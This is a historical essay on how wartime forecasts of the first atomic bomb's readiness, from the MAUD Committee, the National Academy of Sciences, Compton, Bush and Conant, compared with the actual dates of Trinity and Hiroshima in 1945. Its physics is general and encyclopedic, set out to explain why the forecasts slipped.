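# Wartime forecasts of when an atomic bomb would be ready, and how they fared

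## What a bomb required, and when the first ones were ready

The Manhattan Project was the American programme, with British scientists on its staff, that made the first atomic bombs. It grew out of studies in both countries in 1940 and 1941, cost about $2.2 billion by the end of the Second World War, and set off a test explosion in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The United States dropped one bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and another on Nagasaki on 9 August. From 1941 onwards, scientists estimated for their governments how long a bomb would take, and officials gave President Roosevelt a likely year. Near the end, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army, gave the Chief of Staff specific days. How good those forecasts were depends partly on what had to be made, and partly on which of several events in the summer of 1945 counts as the bomb being ready.

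### Fissile material

In December 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann fired neutrons (the uncharged particles in an atom's nucleus) at uranium and found that its nuclei broke into two roughly equal pieces. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch calculated that each break released a great deal of energy, and Frisch named the process fission. Fission also releases neutrons, usually two, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history for the US Department of Energy. Those neutrons can split more nuclei, which release more neutrons. In a bomb, this chain reaction must get a long way through the material before the material blows itself apart.

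The critical mass is the smallest amount of metal that sustains a chain reaction in a given arrangement. It depends on how fast neutrons escape through the metal's surface compared with how fast fission makes new ones inside, according to the official history of the Los Alamos laboratory that the Federation of American Scientists keeps online. Compressing the metal lowers the critical mass, and so does surrounding it with a heavy jacket, or tamper, that sends escaping neutrons back in.

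Ordinary uranium cannot be used for a bomb because more than 99 per cent of it is uranium-238, which fast neutrons can split but which cannot sustain a fast chain reaction. The usable form is uranium-235, which is slightly lighter and makes up about one part in 140. In February 1941 Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley identified another possible material, a new element later named plutonium. By May Seaborg had shown that plutonium-239 was 1.7 times as likely as uranium-235 to undergo fission. Uranium-235 and plutonium were the fissile materials of the wartime programme, but in 1941 nobody could make either by the kilogram.

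Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically identical, so separating them means exploiting the small difference in weight. Raising the share of uranium-235 in this way is enrichment, and the project ended up using three methods of it at Oak Ridge, Tennessee:

- Electromagnetic separation sends a stream of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The lighter atoms bend more, and a separate receiver catches them.
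- Gaseous diffusion pumps a uranium gas against a porous barrier with millions of holes to the square inch. The lighter molecules pass through a little more readily, and the plant repeats the step over and over.
- Thermal diffusion puts a liquid uranium compound between a hot pipe and a cold one. The lighter part tends to gather near the hot wall and rise.

A fourth method, the high-speed centrifuge, was dropped in November 1942 because vibration kept breaking parts of the test machines. The obstacle for every method was scale. According to Gosling, a single electromagnetic separator of the 1940 type would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram.

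Plutonium is made from uranium-238, which turns into plutonium in two steps after absorbing a neutron. A controlled chain reaction supplies the many neutrons needed. The device that does this is now called a nuclear reactor, but during the war it was called a pile, because the first one was a pile of graphite blocks and uranium. Enrico Fermi's team ran that first pile in Chicago on 2 December 1942, at half a watt. The production piles at Hanford, in Washington State, had to be far more powerful, and chemists then had to extract the plutonium. According to *The Taming of Plutonium* (Martz, Freibert and Clark, 2021), the irradiated uranium held at most 250 to 300 parts of plutonium per million, and the chemists had to reduce the intensely radioactive waste to below one part in ten million of the plutonium before anyone could safely handle the product.

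Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, therefore spent much of the war waiting for fissile material. On 2 March 1944 its metallurgists made their first piece of plutonium metal large enough to see without magnification, which weighed 20 milligrams. Shipments in quantity began only in May 1945, according to *The Taming of "49"*, a participant's account whose title uses the wartime code number for plutonium. The participant recalls that the staff knew roughly when the plants would start producing, and that their main task was to have a weapon ready to build as soon as enough material arrived.

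The bomb depended on a workable design as well as on enough material. In the summer of 1944 the design for a plutonium weapon was a long shot, in Gosling's judgement, and if it had failed, the Hanford plutonium would have had no wartime use. For the uranium bomb, though, material was fairly clearly the constraint. Los Alamos froze its design in February 1945 and then waited more than five months for the last of the uranium-235. Forecasting the first bomb's date therefore meant, to a large extent, forecasting when factories of an untried kind would reach a certain output.

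### The gun and the implosion bomb

Once they have enough fissile material, a bomb's designers must keep it below the critical point until the right instant, then get it well past that point very fast. If stray neutrons start the reaction while the pieces are still coming together, the bomb melts or fizzles.

The gun-type bomb deals with this by firing one piece of uranium-235 down a barrel into another. It resembles ordinary artillery, and the engineers trusted it. Carr (2021), in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, notes that Los Alamos tested every component of the uranium version, Little Boy, and confirmed the design with experiments on near-critical assemblies, so nobody felt the need to explode one before using it in war. The laboratory had also planned a plutonium gun, but gave it up in July 1944 after the physicist Emilio Segrè confirmed that plutonium from the piles contained too much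 plutonium-240. This isotope splits spontaneously, and a gun would have brought the pieces together too slowly.

That left implosion, in which a shell of high explosive surrounds a ball of plutonium and squeezes it from all sides at once until the compressed metal is more than critical. The method needs less fissile material and tolerates the stray neutrons, but dozens of detonators have to fire at almost the same moment, and the explosive blocks have to fit and burn with great precision. Most of the senior scientists were unwilling to use such a weapon in combat without testing it first. Kenneth Bainbridge, who directed the test, said one reason was that the enemy might recover the plutonium from a dud.

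Carr notes that Little Boy was reliable but used uranium inefficiently, and that the physicist Norman Ramsey warned in a laboratory memorandum that usable units would, for some time, come too seldom to have much military effect. A steady supply of bombs had to come from implosion designs. Forecasts of the first bomb and forecasts of bombs in quantity could therefore depend on different factories and different designs, so one could be right while the other was badly wrong.

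### The bodies that made the forecasts

The MAUD Committee, which the British government set up in the spring of 1940, was the first official group to put a date on a bomb it thought practicable. It reported in July 1941 that a uranium bomb was feasible and recommended gaseous diffusion on a massive scale to obtain the uranium-235.

The American effort at that point was small and rather slow. A Uranium Committee had existed since October 1939. Vannevar Bush, a science administrator who was good at getting Roosevelt's approval quickly, took control of it in 1940. In June 1941 he became director of a new Office of Scientific Research and Development, which answered directly to the President, and the committee became the office's section S-1. James Conant, the president of Harvard, was Bush's main adviser. Bush also commissioned three reviews during 1941 from the National Academy of Sciences,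 under the physicist Arthur Compton. After the third, Bush reorganised S-1 and gave its main lines of research to three programme chiefs: Compton for the chain reaction, Ernest Lawrence for electromagnetic separation, and Harold Urey for diffusion and the centrifuge.

The Army joined the project in 1942 to build the plants. It established the Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August, and on 17 September it put the project under Groves, an engineer whose earlier work included building the Pentagon. Six days later, by the dates in Atomic Archive's *Manhattan Project Chronology*, Secretary of War Henry Stimson created the Military Policy Committee to oversee the programme. Bush chaired the committee, the Army and the Navy were represented on it, and Groves was in executive charge. From then on S-1 mattered less, and Bush and Groves supplied the forecasts that reached the President and the Army's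 Chief of Staff, General George Marshall.

The MAUD scientists were assessing a project that Britain might never carry out. But Lawrence, Compton, Bush and Groves were mostly predicting when they would finish their own work, often while asking for the money or priority to continue it.

### What "ready" could mean

By the summer of 1945 the project was passing one milestone after another, and a forecaster who said when a bomb would be "ready" could have meant any of at least five of them.

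The earliest milestone is having enough fissile material for one bomb. No source gives the day the plutonium reached that amount, but the date can be narrowed down. Martz and colleagues report that Los Alamos prepared 3.33 kilograms of plutonium metal during May. The core of the test device contained about 6 kilograms and left for the test site on 12 July, so the laboratory had enough by that date at the latest. The uranium was ready slightly later. According to the encyclopedia article *Little Boy*, the first of the bomb's two uranium pieces was completed on 15 June and the second on 24 July. An encyclopedia is not the best authority for this, but the second date fits the shipping record of the last uranium parts reaching the Pacific a few days later.

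A bomb also required a device that worked. At 5.30 in the morning on 16 July 1945, an implosion device exploded on a 100-foot steel tower in the New Mexico desert, in the test that Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had named Trinity. The date is undisputed. In *The Test*, his report to Stimson, Groves put the energy at more than 15,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. Trinity showed only that the implosion design worked, and Little Boy, the first bomb dropped on Japan, was of the other type. Its uranium projectile had left Los Alamos two days before the test.

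The date a bomb was ready at its base is the hardest of these to fix exactly. The base was Tinian, an island in the western Pacific within bomber range of Japan. The cruiser *Indianapolis* delivered the uranium projectile on 26 July, and aircraft brought the remaining uranium on 28 and 29 July. The team put the pieces into the bomb on 30 July, according to the Department of Energy's *Assembling and Delivering the Uranium Bomb*. Atomic Archive's *Final Preparations* gives 31 July as the date the bomb was ready, while the Department of Energy's account and the Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Victory* give 1 August. The official laboratory history, in the chapters that appear online as the Federation of American Scientists' *Weapon Physics Division*, gives 2 August in its summary, but a few pages earlier it describes a completely ready bomb and a team that spent the first four days of August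 waiting for the weather. The best single date is probably 1 August.

Little Boy fell on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, at about 8.15 in the morning local time. The plutonium bomb, Fat Man, fell on Nagasaki on 9 August. Cloud over Japan delayed the first bomb, while a forecast of five days of bad weather led the team to bring the second forward from 11 August. Policy had less effect on the timing. Atomic Archive's *The Potsdam Proclamation* describes the order of 25 July, which allowed an attack after about 3 August, or as soon as the weather permitted. The order can therefore account for only two or three days between readiness and use.

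Steady production, the last meaning, never quite happened in wartime. Groves expected a third bomb after 17 or 18 August. In a telephone call on 13 August, which Wellerstein (2012) reproduces in *The Third Shot and Beyond (1945)*, one of Groves's officers told an Army planner to count on about three a month through October. Japan surrendered the next day. Wellerstein adds that production then fell in the confusion at the end of the war and did not recover until about 1948. September 1945 is therefore only a planned date for steady production, and the gap until 1948 is poor evidence of what the plants could have done if the fighting had continued.

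| Event | Best date in 1945 | Distance from first use | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough plutonium for one bomb | 12 July at the latest | at least 25 days before | Carr |
| Successful test | 16 July | 21 days before | Groves |
| Enough uranium-235 for one bomb | about 24 July | 13 days before | *Little Boy* |
| Bomb ready on Tinian | 1 August, give or take a day | 5 days before | Department of Energy |
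| First use | 6 August | – | Federation of American Scientists |
| Second use | 9 August | 3 days after | Federation of American Scientists |
| Steady production | September (planned) | about a month after | Wellerstein |

By default, the comparisons that follow measure forecasts against the bomb's first use, on 6 August 1945. That date is certain, and first use is close to what the project's leaders cared about; Groves told Stimson after Trinity that the "battle test is what counts". However, cloud over Japan delayed the attack by a few days, and using this date counts that delay against the forecasters.

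For the early forecasts, it hardly matters whether the bomb is counted as ready at the Trinity test or at first use. Suppose someone had predicted on 6 August 1942 that a bomb was two years away. Measured to first use, the slip (how much later the event came than forecast) is twelve months, and the duration ratio (the actual time divided by the forecast time) is 1.50. Measured to Trinity, the slip is a little over eleven months and the ratio is 1.47.

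The definition of "ready" can matter a great deal for promises made in the last few months of the war. A bomb promised for 1 August 1945 was on time if that meant a weapon on Tinian, but five days late if it meant one dropped on Japan. A forecast that specifies an event should be judged by that event. The default applies only where the wording is ambiguous.

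## Forecasts in the scientific feasibility reports of 1941

In July 1941 the MAUD Committee (1941) told the British government that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. This forecast covered the material, not a finished bomb. The Americans completed enough uranium-235 for one bomb on about 24 July 1945, nearly nineteen months after the forecast date. This may not count as a miss, because Britain never built the plant the committee had in mind. In November 1941 an American committee that was much less sure how much uranium a bomb needed gave a later and vaguer date, which turned out to be roughly right.

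### The MAUD date and its assumptions

Physicists ran the MAUD Committee, but the date came from Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), which had consulted a Dr Guy of Metropolitan-Vickers, a heavy electrical engineering firm. The committee passed it on with one stated condition, that "no major difficulty of an entirely unforeseen character" arose. It also wrote only that the material *could* be ready by then. ICI and Guy may have meant a date that was achievable if things went well, though the committee used it as a basis for planning.

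The date of the end of 1943 was for a gaseous diffusion plant that would make a kilogram of uranium-235 a day, enough for about three bombs a month at 25 pounds (11 kilograms) each. The committee put the plant's cost at about £5 million. In December 1940 Francis Simon's group at Oxford had estimated that a plant with this output would take 12 to 18 months to build. When the committee reported, the end of 1943 was about 29 months away. If ICI relied on something like Simon's figure, it was allowing roughly 11 to 17 months for the development and design that had to come first.

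Much of the process still had to be developed. Simon's team had tested copper gauze as the barrier, but with a mixture of carbon dioxide and water vapour, because uranium hexafluoride, the gas the plant would use, was scarce and corrosive. Nobody had yet tested the 20-stage model plant, and the committee advised against really large spending until that was done. Chemists still had to learn to make hexafluoride in bulk. The committee nonetheless thought the process not "unduly difficult as a piece of chemical engineering". The only design change it mentioned was an improvement, finer gauze, which would probably allow a smaller and cheaper plant.

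The committee proposed to set the bomb off with a double gun, in which ordinary explosive fires two halves of the uranium at each other. Dr Ferguson of Woolwich, the home of the Royal Arsenal, estimated that it would take one to two months to work out how to reach the necessary speed. The committee expected this work to cause no further delay, since it could be done while the plant was making uranium. Los Alamos, which opened in the spring of 1943, did not freeze the design of its uranium gun until February 1945. The comparison is a little unfair to Ferguson, because he was estimating the time needed for one problem and not a whole weapon, and because Los Alamos had no reason to hurry before the uranium was ready. But one to two months was still far too short to produce a real design. The committee was nevertheless right that the gun would not delay the bomb, because its design was finished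 before the uranium was ready.

Later in the same report, the committee gave a second, looser date, writing that planning of the factory had to start at once if the weapon was to be available in "say two years from now". Two years from July 1941 is July 1943, five months before ICI expected even the material to be ready. The two-year figure is the one that spread. Atomic Archive's *Turning the Corner*, which describes how a draft reached Bush and Conant in July 1941, gives the forecast as a bomb in approximately two years, without ICI's condition.

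The final version of the report almost certainly dates from July 1941, although the museum page that reproduces the text says that the committee composed it in March. According to Ptak (2008), the committee approved two reports on 15 July, one on the bomb and one on uranium as a source of power, and then disbanded. The library entry for the MAUD Committee's *Report by M.A.U.D. Committee on the Use of Uranium for a Bomb* (1941) also gives July, and Lee (2022), in *Crucial?*, places the final reports in June and July. Churchill Archives Centre's *The blast from an Atomic Bomb* explains that Geoffrey Taylor's study of blast became an appendix to the report, and Taylor did not finish that study until May at the earliest. Using the March date would not change the slip, but it would lengthen the forecast period and so make the proportional error look slightly smaller than it was.

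### How British readers adjusted the date

Churchill's scientific adviser, the physicist Lord Cherwell (Frederick Lindemann), condensed the report for him in a minute that Ruane (2022) dates to 27 August 1941. Cherwell told Churchill that the people working on the problem put the odds at ten to one on success within two years, but that he himself would not bet more than two to one against, or even money. These odds imply a probability of success of about 91 per cent for the scientists and between a third and a half for Cherwell.

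These numbers are unusually useful because most wartime forecasters gave a date without saying how sure they were. Two years after the minute was August 1943, when nobody was close to having a bomb. Cherwell was therefore right to give lower odds than the scientists, and judging by this one outcome, his should perhaps have been lower still. A single failure cannot show that a probability of a third was wrong, but it is stronger evidence against the scientists' 91 per cent.

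The odds made little difference to Cherwell's recommendation, since by his reasoning an even chance, or much less, justified starting. According to the Churchill Archive's *Churchill and Nuclear Weapons*, he argued that it would be unforgivable to let Germany develop a bomb first and either win the war or overturn its result. Churchill told the Chiefs of Staff that he was content with existing explosives but did not want to stand in the way of improvement. By September, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, Churchill, the Chiefs of Staff and the scientific advisers had all accepted the recommendation to go ahead at the highest priority.

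Patrick Blackett, a physicist on the MAUD Committee, disputed his colleagues' conclusion that Britain could build the bomb at home. The biographer Graham Farmelo described Blackett's memoranda on the subject in a physics lecture at Oxford. In Farmelo's paraphrase, Blackett found the conclusion ludicrous, and Farmelo thinks he was right. Blackett was objecting to the plan more than offering a different date. But a completion date for a plant is of little use if the country cannot spare the people to build it, and Blackett seems to have been the only committee member who pressed this point.

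The government also sent the report to a Defence Services Panel of its Scientific Advisory Committee. The National Archives' catalogue entry *Tube Alloys Project* lists the letter with which Lord Hankey forwarded the panel's findings to Sir John Anderson, the minister who took charge of the project. The panel gave a longer range of time than the MAUD Committee had. Its caution was fairly typical. Ruane writes that most government scientists thought Cherwell too optimistic about Britain's chances of making a bomb alone. So Cherwell was on the hopeful side of official opinion, even though he gave much lower odds than the scientists he quoted.

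### The American forecasts of May and November

Arthur Compton's committee for the National Academy of Sciences forecast a date for the bomb two months before the MAUD Committee reported. On 17 May 1941, Compton told the Academy's president in *Report of the Uranium Committee* that separating enough uranium-235 would take three to five years by optimistic estimates, and that atomic bombs could hardly be expected before 1945. He assumed normal development under high pressure. Luck might shorten some of the times, but he thought later dates more likely. He also knew that some British experts expected military results sooner, but he did not change his estimate.

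The estimate of three to five years from May 1941, which its author called optimistic, gave a range of May 1944 to May 1946. The uranium for the first bomb was ready a little over four years after the report, near the middle of that range. "Hardly before 1945" was also correct, but it was only a lower limit and would have been just as correct if the bomb had arrived in 1950.

Compton's committee made its forecast with a poor idea of how the weapon would work. Gosling points out that its report discussed bombs only in connection with slow neutrons, whereas the MAUD scientists had realised that a bomb could work with fast ones. Bush found the report unhelpful because he wanted evidence that uranium would be useful if the United States soon entered the war, and a bomb at some uncertain time after 1944 was weak support for that.

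The same report gives a more precise forecast for the first chain reaction in ordinary uranium. Compton wrote that with enough support the physicists might achieve it within 18 months, by mid-November 1942. Fermi's pile ran about two weeks after that, on 2 December 1942. Compton then suggested that if the pile could make plutonium in abundance, bombs might follow within twelve months. In the next sentence he partly retracted this, saying that the hazards would require some years of development, which brought his forecast to 1945. The Trinity test came 31 months after Fermi's pile first ran. Compton's committee was very good at estimating the timing of an experiment that its own colleagues were preparing. Its twelve-month figure for the industrial step that followed was much too short, and the 1945 forecast proved right only because of the vague allowance for hazards.

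A second report in July also disappointed Bush, and he then asked an enlarged committee to check the MAUD results. In its report of 6 November, the committee now expected bombs "in significant quantity within three or four years" if the country put all possible effort into the programme, but warned that it could estimate the time only very roughly (National Academy of Sciences, 1941).

The dated forecasts of 1941 fall due as follows:

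| Made in 1941 | Forecaster | Event | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May | Compton's committee | Enough separated uranium-235 | May 1944 to May 1946 |
| 17 May | Compton's committee | First chain reaction | mid-November 1942 |
| 15 July | ICI and Guy, for the MAUD Committee | Material for one bomb | end of 1943 |
| 27 August | Scientists quoted by Cherwell | Success, at ten to one on | August 1943 |
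| 27 August | Cherwell | Success, at evens to two to one against | August 1943 |
| 6 November | National Academy of Sciences | Bombs in significant quantity | November 1944 to November 1945 |

The attack on Hiroshima fell within the last window, three months before it closed. The accuracy of the November forecast still depends on what the committee meant by "significant quantity", which it did not define. If it meant a few bombs and a plant producing more, the forecast was good. But the committee also calculated that devastating Germany's military and industrial targets would take 1 to 10 tons of uranium-235. If it meant that much, the forecast was far too optimistic, because the United States had far less by November 1945. The first reading seems more natural, because the separation plants that the committee costed would have made only 1 or 10 kilograms a day.

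The forecast assumed all possible effort, which did not begin straight away either. According to Atomic Archive's *Bush Reports to Roosevelt*, Roosevelt had told Bush in October to move quickly but not to go beyond research and development. Bush forwarded the Academy's report on 27 November, and Roosevelt replied only on 19 January 1942. The Army did not take over construction until that summer. If anything, the delay counts in the forecast's favour, because it held even though the full effort began more than half a year late.

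### Why the November forecast came closer

The Academy committee's knowledge of the bomb itself was strikingly poor. It thought a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, whereas the MAUD Committee had settled on about 11. Most of this range came from one quantity that nobody had managed to measure. The committee calculated the critical radius, the radius of a sphere of critical mass, as

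R = k√(l_t × l_f)

Here l_t is the average distance a neutron travels before it hits any nucleus, l_f is the average distance before it causes a fission, and k is a number that the committee took to be 1.73. Physicists had no supply of pure uranium-235, so they had to measure fast fission in ordinary uranium, and they were unsure how much of it came from uranium-235. L_f was 7 centimetres on the committee's preferred interpretation and 42 on the other. With a thick tamper around the metal, the critical radius was 3.5 centimetres in the first case and 10.5 in the second. Mass grows with the cube of the radius, so this threefold difference in radius meant a 27-fold difference in mass, from about 3 kilograms to about 90.

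The committee's enormous uncertainty about the bomb's mass had rather little effect on the date of the first bomb. A plant that makes a kilogram a day needs two days to supply a 2-kilogram bomb and 100 days to supply a 100-kilogram one, a difference of about three months. By the same arithmetic, the MAUD Committee's better estimate of the mass did almost nothing to improve its forecast of the date. A later American document, the *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, raised the desirable size of a bomb from 5–10 kilograms to 15–25. At the output of the MAUD plant, going from 11 kilograms to 25 would have delayed the first bomb by two weeks.

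This argument assumes that the plant reaches its planned output. If it runs at a tenth of that, every extra kilogram takes ten days, and a heavy bomb can take many months longer. How soon and how well a plant would run depended on engineering, so physicists could not predict it from better measurements of neutrons.

The Academy committee was more careful about the engineering. An appendix to its report listed what a working plant still lacked: a lubricant that hexafluoride would not attack too quickly, a pumping system, automatic controls, a means of cutting out and replacing defective units, and a barrier that industry could manufacture. The committee thought it very unlikely that a diffusion plant of American design could be ready to operate in less than two years, and it allowed another 100 days, barring accidents, for the plant to reach steady production. Counted from the date of the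 report, that meant steady production in February 1944 at the earliest, a little later than ICI's date for having enough material for a bomb.

The two committees were also forecasting different things. The MAUD Committee had dismissed plutonium, thermal diffusion, the electromagnetic method and the centrifuge, so its date depended on one kind of plant. The Academy thought diffusion and the centrifuge were both adequate, and it wanted engineers to develop every promising method in parallel until one was clearly the best. In effect, it was predicting when the first of several methods would succeed, which is safer than predicting the success of any one of them.

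The committee did not need to know which method would succeed, and it would not have guessed well. The project abandoned the centrifuge a year later. The committee doubted that the electromagnetic method could work for large-scale production, but the project later built an electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge. The committee also left out plutonium, an omission that Atomic Archive's *The British Mission* finds surprising given the discoveries already made at Berkeley.

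There are less flattering explanations for the forecast's accuracy. The Academy's forecasters had copies of the MAUD reports, so they could take somebody else's estimate and add to it. They also gave a year-long window, where ICI had named a single date. And they badly underestimated the cost. They expected to spend $50 million to $100 million on the separation plant and about $30 million on everything else, for a total of at most $130 million. By the end of 1945 the project had cost about $1.9 billion, about 15 times as much. The figures are not directly comparable, because the larger one covers several plants and the whole plutonium effort. Still, the programme was fast largely because it pursued expensive alternatives side by side. "All possible effort" turned out to mean far more than the committee had costed, and it seems doubtful that three or four years would have been enough on its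 budget.

### Scoring a plan that nobody carried out

A defender of the MAUD date can say that comparing it with the actual date is unfair, because the committee forecast what would happen if Britain or its ally built a certain plant without delay. A year later, Brown writes, Britain lacked the steel and skilled labour for even a pilot separation plant, and Anderson warned Churchill that building the full works was out of the question in wartime. A plan's completion date is never tested if nobody carries out the plan, so the gap between the end of 1943 and July 1945 cannot simply be treated as the committee's error.

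This objection is correct, but the stated condition excuses less than it seems to. It covered only entirely unforeseen difficulties, and the shortage of skilled labour had been foreseen. The committee had written that the plant would need the same highly skilled workers as turbine-making, and that it was already having trouble finding scientists. Blackett had also warned of the shortage. Farmelo, who otherwise admires the report, thinks the committee seriously misjudged how easy manufacture would be in Britain. In its favour, the committee had asked for the highest priority and left open which side of the Atlantic the plant should be on. If the forecast applied to a plant on either side, Britain's shortages count much less against the forecast date than against the British programme.

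The cost estimate can be judged without a finished plant, because the Academy committee priced the same scheme. Its appendix says the English diffusion method would need 70,000 square metres of barrier to make a kilogram a day, the same area as in Simon's design, and puts the cost at $50 million. The MAUD figure of £5 million was about $20 million at the wartime exchange rate of roughly four dollars to the pound. The American estimate was not authoritative, because it was based on only preliminary sketches of the British unit. But the diffusion plant the Americans later built in Tennessee, to a different design, cost far more than either figure. Most of the expense of such a plant is machinery and skilled work, so a committee that underestimated the expense probably also underestimated the work and the time it would take.

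Something similar is true of the time allowed for design. Perhaps a year to a year and a half was optimistic for developing an untried industrial process whose first model plant had not yet been tested, whether or not the full works were ever built. Ferguson's estimate of one to two months for the gun was even more optimistic, but that error could not have changed the date, because the uranium was always going to take longer than the gun.

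The American programme offers a partial test of the date itself. The MAUD Committee wrote that any considerable delay in the decision would put back the weapon by an equal amount, so it is reasonable to start its 29 months later. Counted from Roosevelt's reply of 19 January 1942, they end in early July 1944, more than a year before the material was ready. Counted from 17 September 1942, when Groves took charge, they end in early March 1945, still more than four months too early. The second starting point is very generous to the forecast, because it allows fourteen extra months of research and applies an estimate for one £5 million plant to a programme with an American budget and three methods of enrichment.

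A determined British team that kept to Simon's design might have avoided some of the Americans' detours, and nobody can prove that it would not have finished sooner. But it would have had to work under air attack and with a small fraction of the money. Comparison with the American project cannot show exactly how wrong the MAUD date was, but it makes it hard to believe that Britain would have come close to meeting that date if it had tried.

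## Schedules drawn up by programme leaders and sent to the President, 1942 to 1943

Most of the 1941 forecasts came from committees that were judging whether a bomb was possible. From January 1942 the leaders of the American programme drew up schedules for their own work, and Bush took several of them to Roosevelt along with requests for money, priority or a decision. The forecasts became less accurate before they improved. At the start of the year Compton aimed for a bomb in January 1945, which was seven months too early. By June, Bush and Conant expected one by early 1944, which was well over a year too early. In December the Military Policy Committee returned to roughly Compton's date, and in the body of its report it gave a more careful forecast that missed by about five weeks.

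The table compares each forecast of a bomb with the date of the attack on Hiroshima, and Compton's forecast of a chain reaction with the date Fermi's pile first ran.

| Made | Forecaster | Event | Forecast date | Slip | Duration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1942 | Compton | First chain reaction | January 1943 | 1 month early | 0.92 |
| January 1942 | Compton | Deliverable bomb | January 1945 | 7 months | 1.20 |
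| 9 March 1942 | Bush | Completion of the project | 1944 | 7 to 19 months | 1.21 to 1.88 |
| 23 May 1942 | S-1 programme chiefs | Six bombs | July 1944 | at least 13 months | at least 1.52 |
| 13 June 1942 | Bush and Conant | A bomb | early 1944 | 16 to 19 months | 1.75 to 2.03 |
| 15 December 1942 | Military Policy Committee, in its summary | Start of bomb production | about New Year 1945 | 7 months | 1.29 |
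| June 1943 | Bush | A bomb | early January 1945 | 7 months | 1.39 |

### Compton's timetable of January 1942

Compton took charge of the plutonium work in December 1941. He scheduled a controlled chain reaction for January 1943 and a deliverable bomb for January 1945. Fermi's pile produced the chain reaction on 2 December 1942, a month early. The first plutonium bomb used in the war fell on Nagasaki on 9 August 1945, seven months late.

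All of the error was in the industrial part of the schedule. Compton allowed two years to get from a chain reaction to a bomb, but the work took 32 months from the pile to Nagasaki, a third longer than planned. He had already doubled his estimate for that step from the twelve months he suggested, and then partly retracted, in May 1941. The overall ratio of 1.20 slightly understates the industrial overrun because the physicists achieved the chain reaction a month early.

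In *Those early days as we remember them (Part VII)*, Norman Hilberry, a physicist and Compton's general aide, described the work the schedule had to cover. The project's staff, who first met officially on 3 and 4 January 1942, wanted a pile that ran at about a million kilowatts, ten times the power of a typical large generating station, to make about a kilogram of plutonium a day. Chemists would have to extract each day's kilogram by remote control from at least a hundred tons of uranium. The world's supply of plutonium was then a countable number of atoms. Apart from a group of chemists in California, nearly everyone on the project was a physicist. They had good grounds for dating the chain reaction, their own experiment, but very little basis for dating the rest.

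January 1945 may not have been Compton's best guess. Hilberry recalls a desperately tight schedule and a staff who thought Germany might be 18 months to two years ahead. A manager in that position may set a date because the work has to be done by then, even without expecting to meet it. If January 1945 was a target, finishing seven months late on a three-year programme was rather good.

Luck probably played a part too. On 16 January the leaders of S-1 made tentative estimates of when each production method would give results. The physicist Henry Smyth, who belonged to S-1, calls these estimates "no more than guesses" in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, his 1945 account of the project for the government, because the data were very incomplete and hardly anyone had begun to apply them to plant design. Compton made his timetable that same month with the same data.

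### Bush's report of March 1942

On 9 March 1942 Bush sent Roosevelt a progress report. In the covering letter, *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (Bush, 1942), he wrote that the explosive would apparently be more powerful than he had thought, that a bomb seemed to need less of it, and that production looked more certain. He added that the way ahead was still exceedingly difficult and that the time schedule had not changed.

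The letter does not give the schedule, but Smyth writes that the attached report contemplated completing the project in 1944. According to Gosling, Bush thought a bomb was possible in 1944 if the government expedited matters. Gosling's account is weaker, since it describes a conditional possibility rather than a plan. Either way, the year was wrong, by seven months if Bush meant the end of 1944 and by nineteen if he meant the beginning.

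It is also unclear what had stayed unchanged. Bush had discussed the Academy's report with Roosevelt in person on 27 November 1941, according to Reed, a physicist who has worked through the project's archives. That report's window opened in November 1944, so it included only the last few weeks of that year. Perhaps Bush had settled on the short end of the Academy's range. He may instead have been thinking of his meeting with Roosevelt in October 1941, when he was presenting British conclusions and the British date was the end of 1943. In that case, he did not mention that the schedule had slipped.

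Roosevelt was badly placed to compare the forecast dates because he did not keep the reports. Bush mentions in his letter that the President had returned the earlier ones to him for safekeeping, and Reed found a note of 11 March in which Roosevelt returned this one as well. Only Bush, who made the forecasts, had all the dates.

Bush deserves some credit for not promising an earlier bomb, because he could have used either of two pieces of news to do so. He had just learned that a bomb might need less material, and he told Roosevelt that Lawrence's success with electromagnetic separation might offer a short cut.

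In the letter, Bush also said he believed that by the summer he could select the most promising methods and start the production plants. That summer, S-1 still had four methods and no way to choose among them, and Roosevelt did not approve the full-scale plants until 28 December. Missing a forecast of a few months by that much was good reason to doubt the one for 1944. Roosevelt had replied to the March report within two days, saying he wanted the whole thing pushed with "due regard to time". Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, treats this note as authority to build weapons and not just to study them.

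### The estimates of May and June 1942

On 14 May Conant told Bush that five methods were about equally likely to succeed: the centrifuge, diffusion, electromagnetic separation, graphite piles and heavy-water piles. Taking all five to production would commit the government to $500 million. Nine days later Conant met the programme chiefs to discuss what to build. Hershberg, in *Conant & the Bomb*, describes the outcome as informal predictions that six bombs might be ready by July 1944, and possibly by 1 January 1944.

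The chiefs agreed on this date but not on which method would meet it. As with the Academy's forecast, the date could still be met if one method failed, but having several methods gave much less protection against a problem that delayed them all. Every plant needed high priority for scarce materials and skilled workers, and nobody had built anything like any of them before.

Conant was also poorly placed to challenge the estimates. Each chief was arguing for a method he wanted to build. Conant admitted to Bush that if he did not approve everyone's method, some of those disappointed might appeal to the country's leading physicists, which would have been disastrous for a secret project. He also feared that Germany might be as much as a year ahead, and wrote that a three-month delay might be fatal. Hershberg concludes that he recommended continuing with every method out of despair at the lack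 of agreement rather than enthusiasm.

In 1965 the journalist Stephane Groueff showed Conant some of the papers from that spring. Conant did not remember the meeting, but when he came to the date of 1 July 1944 he remarked, "That was wrong by a year" (Groueff, 1965, *Interview with Dr. James Conant*). Groueff protested that the scientists had been amazingly close, and Conant replied, "You think so?" He was more interested in the condition the chiefs had attached to their recommendation. They had recommended the programme only if the urgency justified what was in effect an all-out effort, and Conant thought that only the President could decide that.

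Conant's verdict was a little generous to the chiefs, who had predicted six bombs rather than one. By the time Japan surrendered, the project had used two and expected to produce about three a month, so the sixth would have been ready around the end of September 1945, roughly fifteen months late.

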